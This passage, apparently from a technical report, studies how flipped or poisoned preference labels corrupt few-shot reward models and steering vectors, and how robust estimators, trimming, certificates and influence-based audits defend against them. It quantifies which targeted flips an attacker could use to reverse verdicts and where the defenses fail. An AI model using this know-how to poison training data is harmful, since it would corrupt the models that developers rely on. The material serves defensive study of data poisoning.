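An estimator that removes distant points can only help if the bad points are distant. A flip increases the squared distance between a pair's feature difference and the true mean μ by

‖−d − μ‖² − ‖d − μ‖² = 4 d · μ.

On average, a flip adds 4‖μ‖² to a pair's squared distance. If μ has length B/40, as in the running example, that is an increase of a quarter of one percent. A sound pair whose feature difference is 1 percent longer than another's has a squared distance about 2 percent larger, eight times the effect of the flip. The twelve flips that reverse the verdict add more, because an attacker chooses them for their large contributions, but still only about 1 percent each on average when t lies along μ.

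The flipped pairs stand out only in the direction of the attack, where their contributions are large and negative. But honest contributions in that direction are also negative for 31 percent of the pairs when ρ is 0.5, and for 46 percent when it is 0.1. The wide variation in honest preferences makes the most damaging flips possible and also makes them hard to detect.

### Robust averages in steering

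The best test on real language-model embeddings is the steering study by Anderson and colleagues. They tried replacing the mean with the Lee-Valiant estimator, the median of means, quantum entropy scoring and a coordinate-wise trimming method. Only the Lee-Valiant estimator helped consistently. Most of the others gave almost the same result as the plain mean of the corrupted data, and quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these methods did poorly because the uncorrupted data were not normally distributed, and that having more dimensions than data points made the problem worse.

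This is the opposite of what happened in the simulations, where the median of means beat Lee-Valiant. Which estimator works better seems to depend on the shape of the data, which a developer with a hundred pairs has little chance of determining.

| Corruption | Effect of the Lee-Valiant estimator on steering |
|---|---|
| Random text | as good as clean data up to 30% corruption |
| Mislabeled pairs | nearly as good as clean data, except at 40% |
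| Pairs for an opposed behavior | removes most of the harm, including the unwanted behavior |
| Pairs for a similar behavior | inconsistent, sometimes discards sound pairs |

In the second row, the Lee-Valiant estimator restored much of the length that the steering vector had lost, but the vector's direction stayed about as far off as it was without the defense. A centroid reward model's rankings depend only on direction, so the estimator would have done almost nothing to correct them.

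The last row matters because hostile pairs can resemble honest ones. In one test, Anderson and colleagues corrupted examples of wealth seeking with examples of power seeking. The steering vectors for the two behaviors have a cosine of 0.77. The estimator treated sound pairs as outliers, and its result was closer to the injected behavior than the plain mean was. Hostile pairs that promote long answers would probably also be hard to filter out, since long answers are often better.

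They also tried taking a robust average of each group of responses before subtracting, and subtracting within each pair before taking a robust average of the differences. The order makes no difference for a plain mean, but with robust averages, subtracting first usually removed less of the corruption. This may be because the two groups were well separated, so a misplaced response stood out in its group. Preferred and rejected responses overlap much more. Even with ten times as many pairs, the Lee-Valiant estimator left part of the harm in place, so a lack of data cannot fully explain the remaining harm.

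### A certificate for few-shot classifiers

A developer can avoid estimating a high-dimensional center by measuring a new input's distance to each labeled example and trimming those distances. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) does this for classifiers that learn from a few examples per class, such as five photographs of each of five bird species. A pretrained model turns every example into an embedding, and the classifier handles a new input as follows.

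1. Measure the distance from the new input to each of the K examples of a class.
2. Sort the distances, drop the K′ smallest and the K′ largest, and average the rest.
3. Repeat this for every class and choose the class with the smallest average.

Suppose the distances for one class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and K′ is 1. The trimmed average is 3. An attacker who controls one example can raise this average most by moving the nearest example to a distance of 5 or more. The classifier then averages 3, 4 and 5, so the result cannot exceed 4. In general, T poisoned examples can shift the averaged window by at most T places, as long as T is no larger than K′. If the chosen class still wins after its window shifts up T places and every other class's window shifts down T places, no attack of that size can change the prediction. Wang and colleagues prove that, for the largest T that meets this condition,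 some attack with one more example can at least produce a tie.

K′ can be at most (K − 1)/2, rounded down, which caps the guarantee.

| Examples per class | Most poisoned examples per class that a certificate can cover |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 7 |

Any particular input may have a smaller certificate. On three image collections and one set of newsgroup posts, the method was about as accurate as standard few-shot classifiers when there was no attack. Its guaranteed accuracy under attack was higher than the accuracy those classifiers achieved against one specific attack. Wang and colleagues also attacked their own method on bird photographs, with 15 classes, 15 examples per class and K′ = 5. It classified 98.0 percent of inputs correctly with no poisoned examples, 94.0 percent with four per class, 53.6 percent with six, and none with eight.

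These results don't carry over directly to preferences. The method works because a photograph of a sparrow lies close to other photographs of sparrows. Preferred responses don't form such a cluster, and the distance between two responses probably depends more on their topics than on their quality. One flipped label also corrupts an example in both classes, since the preferred and rejected responses trade places. Finally, a reward model has to rank two responses rather than classify one.

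The shifting window does carry over if contributions take the place of distances. Sort the contributions to a verdict from smallest to largest, c₍₁₎ to c₍ₙ₎, and drop K′ at each end. No change to any T pairs, with T at most K′, can reverse the verdict if

c₍K′₊₁₋T₎ + … + c₍n₋K′₋T₎ > 0.

For the ten pairs with K′ = 1 and T = 1, the sum is −2 − 2 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 1, so no change to one pair can alter the verdict, even if an attacker rewrites the texts. The plain mean has no guarantee against such an attacker unless the developer limits lengths. With a hundred pairs and the largest possible K′, the certificate covers about 19 pairs at ρ = 0.5 and about 4 at ρ = 0.1. It also covers pairs that an attacker has already changed, because the original set differs from the developer's set only in those pairs. As described above, verdicts reached this way may form a cycle, with A preferred to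 B, B to C, and C to A. The method therefore suits a model that only has to choose between two responses better than one that supplies scores for reinforcement learning.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

Yang and colleagues take a different approach in their work on robust DPO. They rank all pairs by the length of d, which determines how far a flip would shift the gradient. Trim-K removes the K longest pairs before training, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but reduces their weight. The pair with rank r, counted from the longest, gets the weight

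exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ) for r ≤ K,

and all the shorter pairs keep a weight of 1. A small τ comes close to removing the long pairs, and a large one leaves them almost untouched.

Yang and colleagues prove that after Trim-K, no attack with at most K flips can move the gradient away from its clean value by more than

(clean bias) + Kδ/(N − K).

N is the number of pairs, and δ is the gradient shift from flipping the longest pair that remains after trimming. The clean bias is the error from leaving out K pairs even if all labels are sound, and it is at most (Kδ + S_K)/N, where S_K is the sum of the K largest possible shifts. Without any defense, K flips can move the gradient by at most S_K/N. When the limit on the clean bias is substituted into the guarantee with trimming, that guarantee is never better than the one without it. If five of a hundred equally long pairs may have flipped labels, the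 limit is 0.15 times the shift from one flip with trimming and 0.05 times without it. Trimming can still help when the actual clean bias is much smaller than its limit. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't rank the methods.

Their main experiment used a linear model trained on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30 percent of the labels flipped as a deliberately severe test. The table shows how far the model's choices among 100 candidate responses differed from those of a model trained on clean labels, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (zero means identical choices). The penalty discourages the weights from moving far from their starting point.

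| Training method | Random flips | Longest pairs flipped | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DPO corrected for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

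Trim-K works very well in the third column, where the attacker flips exactly the pairs that it removes. Against the targeted attack, it slightly increased the damage because it removed only 42 percent of the flipped pairs, along with many sound ones. The penalty provided most of the protection against that attack, and adding trimming to it helped a little. Methods for noisy labels can increase the damage from a targeted attack. In the last row, a correction that assumes random errors cut the damage from random flips to a quarter but nearly quadrupled the damage from the targeted attack.

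These defenses distort the reward model even when all the labels are clean. With K still set to 30 percent of the pairs, Trim-K moved the model by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007. The penalty alone moved it by 0.069, more than random flips did without any defense.

Trimming did less well in smaller experiments, which used 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. Yang and colleagues ran the targeted attack with 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the labels flipped. Trim-K without a penalty did not beat ordinary DPO in any of the twelve cases. With the penalty, both trimming methods beat ordinary DPO at 20 and 30 percent but lost to it at 5 percent, where the defense distorted the model more than the attack did. In another test, they flipped 20 percent of the labels and chose K by comparing the results with the clean model, which a real developer couldn't do. For Trim-K without a penalty, the best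 K was zero in eight of nine runs.

In a centroid model, a pair's effect on a verdict depends on its contribution d · t, which the pair's length also predicts poorly. If all pairs are equally long, Trim-K removes pairs roughly at random and lowers the flip budget in proportion. Even when the longest pair has the largest contribution, removing it may not help. In the ten-pair example, removing the pair that contributes 6 leaves a total of 4, and flipping the pair that contributes 3 then brings the total to −2. The flip budget is still one because the pair that posed the greatest risk also supplied most of the evidence for the verdict.

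## Auditing labels by their influence

In an audit, the developer has someone check the labels that a verdict depends on most, rather than removing pairs without checking their labels, as trimming does. To find those labels, the developer measures influence, the estimated change in a model's output when one training label is reweighted, removed or flipped. Formulas and worked numbers are original calculations unless a sentence names a source.

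### Dropping a label and flipping it

In a centroid model, a label's influence can be computed exactly without retraining. Dropping pair i lowers S, the total behind a verdict, by the pair's contribution cᵢ, and flipping its label lowers S by twice as much. In the ten-pair example, flipping the label of the pair with the largest contribution reverses a verdict that dropping the pair leaves unchanged, so an audit has to test flips as well as removals.

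In a logistic head, where changing one label also affects the other pairs, the usual approximation takes a single step from the fitted weights θ toward the new minimum of the loss. The score gap θ · t on a test comparison t then falls by about

- pᵢ (t · H⁻¹dᵢ) after dropping pair i, and
- t · H⁻¹dᵢ after flipping its label,

where H = λI + Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) dⱼdⱼᵀ. The terms have the following meanings.

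- dᵢ is the pair's feature difference and pᵢ is, as before, the probability that the fitted head gives to the opposite label. Their product is the pair's push on the weights.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss in every direction. Its inverse converts a push into a movement of the weights.
- t selects the part of that movement that affects this verdict.

The formula for flipping has no pᵢ because a flip always shifts the gradient by dᵢ. Flipping a label therefore has about 1/pᵢ times the influence of dropping the pair. Under a heavy penalty, pᵢ is close to one half and the factor is about 2, as in a centroid model. For a pair that the head fits with 95 percent confidence, pᵢ is 0.05 and the factor is 20.

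In the helpfulness and safety example with λ = 1, the safer response wins by 1.31. Flipping four safety labels reverses this result, but dropping pairs reverses it only if all ten safety pairs are removed. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* found a similar gap in real classifiers. The table shows the average number of training labels in the sets it found, using the better of two removal methods.

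| Dataset | Training examples | Relabeled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67 | 440 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 637 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 412 |

These sets come from the approximation, so confirming them requires retraining on the changed labels. When the experimenters did this, the prediction changed in only 51 to 87 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and features.

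### Why a small set calls for refitting

The approximation assumes that one label hardly changes the curvature, but in a few-shot set, a single pair may be the only one that covers a direction, like the politeness pair in the earlier example. The table compares the formula with an exact refit for that pair.

| Penalty λ | Weight on politeness | Fall after dropping, formula | Actual | Fall after flipping, formula | Actual |
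|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.84 | 5.2 | 161 | 10.5 |

With a light penalty, the formula understates the harm of dropping the pair by a factor of six and overstates the harm of flipping it by a factor of fifteen. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first error in ordinary linear regression, where the formula understates the effect of dropping a point by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Here h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point determines its own fitted value. A similar correction fixes both removal figures in the table.

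Developers of large models use the approximation because retraining for every label would take too much compute. Retraining is practical for a reward model fitted to a hundred pairs on fixed embeddings. The fitted weights are always a combination of the hundred feature differences, so each refit has only a hundred unknowns. Testing each flip on its own takes 100 refits, and testing every pair of flips takes 4,950.

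### Searching 15,000 pairs for biased labels

So far, influence has meant a pair's effect on one verdict. To search for wrong labels, a developer can instead measure each pair's effect on the total loss over a trusted set. Pairs that raise this loss may be mislabeled.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on reward models made by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In one experiment, they imitated annotators who prefer long answers by marking the longer response as preferred in a fifth of the pairs, which flipped 6.56 percent of all labels. In the other, they flipped 4.17 percent of the labels to favor responses that two language models rated as sycophantic, meaning that they flatter the user or agree too readily.

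Each bias had its own trusted set. One had 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response was preferred, and the other had 171 in which the less sycophantic response was preferred. The table shows the probability that a flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than an unflipped one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the trusted set | 0.800 | 0.711 |
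| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty between the responses | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the trusted set (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

At the same false-alarm rate, influence also found more of the flipped pairs than GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro did when judging the pairs directly. The advantage over GPT-4o was small for length (5.3 percent) and larger for sycophancy (14.8 percent).

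A detector with a score of 0.8 still leaves many pairs to check. When set to catch 80 percent of the length flips, it also flagged 34 percent of the correctly labeled pairs. Out of 15,000 pairs, it flagged about 5,500, of which about 790, or one in seven, were flipped. At the same rates, a developer with a hundred pairs would check 37 to find five flipped ones.

The choice of trusted set mattered more than its size. Fifty pairs were enough to detect length bias about as well as the full set, and a hundred were enough for sycophancy. But a trusted set in which the longer response was always preferred gave a score of 0.202, so the detector mostly flagged correct labels. With 145 concise pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the score was 0.620.

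Min and colleagues then ran the search on the original labels of HH-RLHF. Four people, two of them authors, judged the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the recorded labels.

| Pairs judged | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

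This is good evidence that influence finds real errors, particularly those related to length. But flipping the labels in the first group automatically would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38, which is a reason not to flip flagged labels without checking them.

Min and colleagues tested automatic flipping on the data with planted errors. The next table gives the accuracy of the retrained reward models in percent. The last column is a calculated average, weighted by the number of pairs.

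| Training labels | Shorter response is better | Longer response is better | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| After flipping the 9.84% most suspicious | 64.1 | 38.1 | 49.3 |
| Original | 58.5 | 41.8 | 49.0 |

Accuracy rose by 14 points on the pairs that had guided the flipping and fell by 7 on the others. Since none of the three models beats guessing overall, the test shows that flipping changed how the model scores length, but gives little evidence that it made the model better at judging responses. The result for sycophancy is more encouraging, since the same step raised the combined accuracy from 64 to 70 percent, though on only 321 pairs.

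A separate simulation used influence to correct an annotator's habits instead of single labels. A simulated non-expert weighed qualities such as correctness and verbosity differently from an expert, who had labeled only 432 pairs. Adjusting the non-expert's weights to favor the helpful pairs over the harmful ones raised agreement with the expert by 15.8 points, from about 73 percent.

### Two votes out of 57,477

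Another kind of audit needs no trusted set and looks for the smallest set of labels whose removal would change a conclusion. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for public leaderboards of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, for example, visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their votes into a score for each model. The search has four steps.

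1. Pick one model inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
2. Use the removal formula to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between their scores.
3. Drop the votes that support the current order most, up to a fixed share of the data.
4. Refit the scores exactly and see whether the order has changed.

The next table shows how many votes it took to change the leader and how often the leader stayed the same when the researchers dropped 1 percent of the votes at random.

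| Leaderboard (human votes) | Votes dropped | Share | Leader survives random 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77% of runs |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% | 100% |

In both of the decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a version of GPT-4 lost to a far weaker model. GPT-5.1, a newer language model, preferred GPT-4's answer both times. The ranking was fragile partly because the leader's margin was narrow. After the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 votes to change the leader. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators.

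The method carries over to reward models because a leaderboard is a logistic head with simple features. Each model has its own entry in the feature difference, which is 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for every other model. The leaderboard percentages don't apply to reward models, since they depend on how close the top models are. A leaderboard has far more votes than scores to fit, so many votes contradict the fitted scores. For an upset, pᵢ is close to one, and dropping the vote does almost as much as flipping it. A few-shot head fits nearly all its labels, so pᵢ is small and a search limited to removals would miss most of the damage that flipped labels can do.

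The search can prove that a ranking is fragile, because the refit is exact. But it may miss a small set of decisive votes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't prove that a ranking is robust. In a centroid model, sorting the contributions can prove either.

### Labels that mask one another

One reason such a search can fail is masking, where several influential points hide each other's effect, as the ten safety pairs do. With λ = 1, dropping all ten lowers the score gap by 1.63 and reverses the verdict. The formula estimates a reduction of 0.07 for dropping one pair, which adds up to 0.7 for all ten, too little to reverse the verdict. The estimate is too low because removing any one pair has little effect while the other nine remain. The first removal lowers the gap by 0.07 and the last by 0.40.

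For linear regression, Hu and colleagues proved that dropping c identical copies of a point always has more than c times the effect of dropping one. They also describe the opposite case, in which two points each seem harmful but their effects partly cancel when both are dropped.

The remedy is to drop one point, refit, and rank the others again. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compares this with faster methods on simulated and real data. In one test, a line was fitted to 1,000 points with a downward trend and ten distant points that made the fitted line slope upward. Methods that add up the effects of single points selected a mixture of both groups, and removing that mixture left the line sloping upward. Refitting after each removal identified exactly the ten distant points. With exact refits, this was the only method that passed all the tests,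 though the tests covered only linear regression. It can still fail on data designed to defeat it, which an attacker who injects preference pairs might be able to produce.

Masking can't distort the count in a centroid model, where the effects of several labels add up exactly. It can defeat a search for wrong labels that has no trusted set, however. A common method of this kind uses self-influence, the effect of a training point on its own loss. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), mislabeled points often have high self-influence because the model has to bend to accommodate them. In a logistic head, self-influence is

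pᵢ² (dᵢ · H⁻¹dᵢ).

Suppose someone has flipped six of the ten safety labels. With λ = 1, the head now scores less safe responses slightly higher, and the four unflipped labels have 1.8 times the self-influence of the flipped ones. If all feature differences are at right angles to each other, as they nearly are in many few-shot sets, flipping a label doesn't change its self-influence.

Influence scores are best at finding wrong labels when correct labels are numerous and clear-cut. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90 percent of the mislabeled images of handwritten digits with less than 1 percent false alarms. On chest X-rays, the scores of wrong and right labels overlapped much more. Preferences between two long answers are probably more like the X-rays than the digits.

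### When the trusted set is as large as the training set

Fifty trusted pairs would add little to a training set of 15,000, but they are half the size of a few-shot set. A developer with a few-shot set might do better to train on the trusted pairs than to use them for auditing.

In the earlier case, a hundred pairs are spread over 400 directions, and the mean feature difference is half as long as the standard deviation in any one direction. A pair's influence on the trusted set is then its contribution dᵢ · t̄, where t̄ is the average feature difference of the trusted pairs. With few trusted pairs, t̄ is mostly noise.

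| Trusted pairs | Chance that a flipped label looks more suspicious than a sound one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 67% |
| unlimited | 76% |

If 20 of the hundred labels are wrong at random, the 20 labels that fifty trusted pairs mark as most suspicious include about five of the wrong ones, compared with four if the 20 were picked at random. Adding the fifty pairs to the training set helps far more. By the earlier calculation, the original hundred labels are worth 36 correct ones for a typical comparison, and all 150 together are worth about 81.

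Fifty trusted pairs were enough in the length experiment because they all agreed about length. Their average therefore pointed clearly in one direction, and the flipped labels all went against it. Trusted pairs are worth keeping out of training if the developer suspects a particular bias and can choose pairs that expose it. A general collection of good labels is better used for training, apart from those needed to measure accuracy.

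A test on reward models that did not target a specific bias supports this caution. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used 100 validation pairs to rank about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries by influence. Dropping the worst tenth improved accuracy on 1,000 test pairs by 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant.

A trusted set also can't reveal errors on subjects it doesn't cover. If the trusted pairs differ only in helpfulness, every safety label in the example has zero influence on them, whether or not it was flipped. A topic that makes up 2 percent of all comparisons has a 36 percent chance of being absent from fifty trusted pairs chosen at random. The developer should therefore choose some pairs for each topic where an error would be serious.

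### What a high score doesn't prove

A label with a large influence on a verdict may be the best label in the set. In the ten-pair example, the pair that contributes 6 may be the one most similar to the test comparison, and the ten safety labels are influential because so few others address safety.

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* reports a direct test of how often influential labels are wrong. The experimenters flipped 30 percent of the training labels. For each prediction that became wrong, they then searched for the smallest set of labels that would change the prediction if reversed. On hate speech, 87 percent of the labels in these sets had been flipped. The share was 38 percent on film reviews and 34 percent on loans, barely more than the 30 percent expected in a random selection.

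Even when a label is clearly wrong, the developer can't tell from the label alone why it is wrong, because a tired annotator and a hostile one can make the same error on the same pair. The developer can conclude only which labels deserve a second look. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, propose contesting a prediction by showing that the examples in its decisive set are mislabeled or irrelevant.

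### Rank, relabel, refit, recount

For a few-shot reward model, these findings suggest the following procedure.

1. **Rank.** Choose the comparisons that matter, and list the labels that support each verdict, from the largest effect down. In a centroid model the effect is the contribution cᵢ. In a logistic head it is the fall in the score gap when the developer flips the label and refits. If an attacker has already produced a wrong verdict, the flipped labels responsible are among those that support it.
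2. **Relabel blind.** Give the top pairs to a trusted person who didn't label them before, mixed with about as many random ones. Shuffle the two responses, hide the old label and the score, and allow ties. The random pairs show how often a second opinion differs anyway.
3. **Refit.** Correct the labels that the second person rejects, remove the ties, and fit the model again. Then make a new ranking, since the corrections may expose labels that were masked before.
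4. **Recount the flip budget.** Count only labels that nobody has confirmed, because the confirmed ones are no longer in doubt.

In a centroid model, the developer can stop once the positive contributions of the unconfirmed labels add up to at most S/2, because errors among those labels cannot have changed the verdict. In the ten-pair example, confirming the label that contributes 6 raises the budget from one flip to three, and confirming the next raises it to four. After a third confirmation, the remaining positive contributions are 2, 1 and 1. They add up to less than 5, so the verdict would be the same whatever the other seven labels should have been.

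The next table gives the corresponding numbers for a hundred pairs with normally distributed contributions, if the second person confirms every label.

| ρ | Flip budget before the audit | Labels to confirm before the verdict is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 26 |
| 1 | 22 | 26 |

Having a second person relabel between a quarter and a third of the set thus protects one of the reward model's verdicts, provided that person labels correctly. It doesn't help when an attacker has altered the texts or images so that honest people choose the label the attacker wants. Each further verdict has its own list of influential labels. When the comparisons that matter have little in common, a few of these lists cover most of a hundred pairs, so it is simpler to relabel the whole set.
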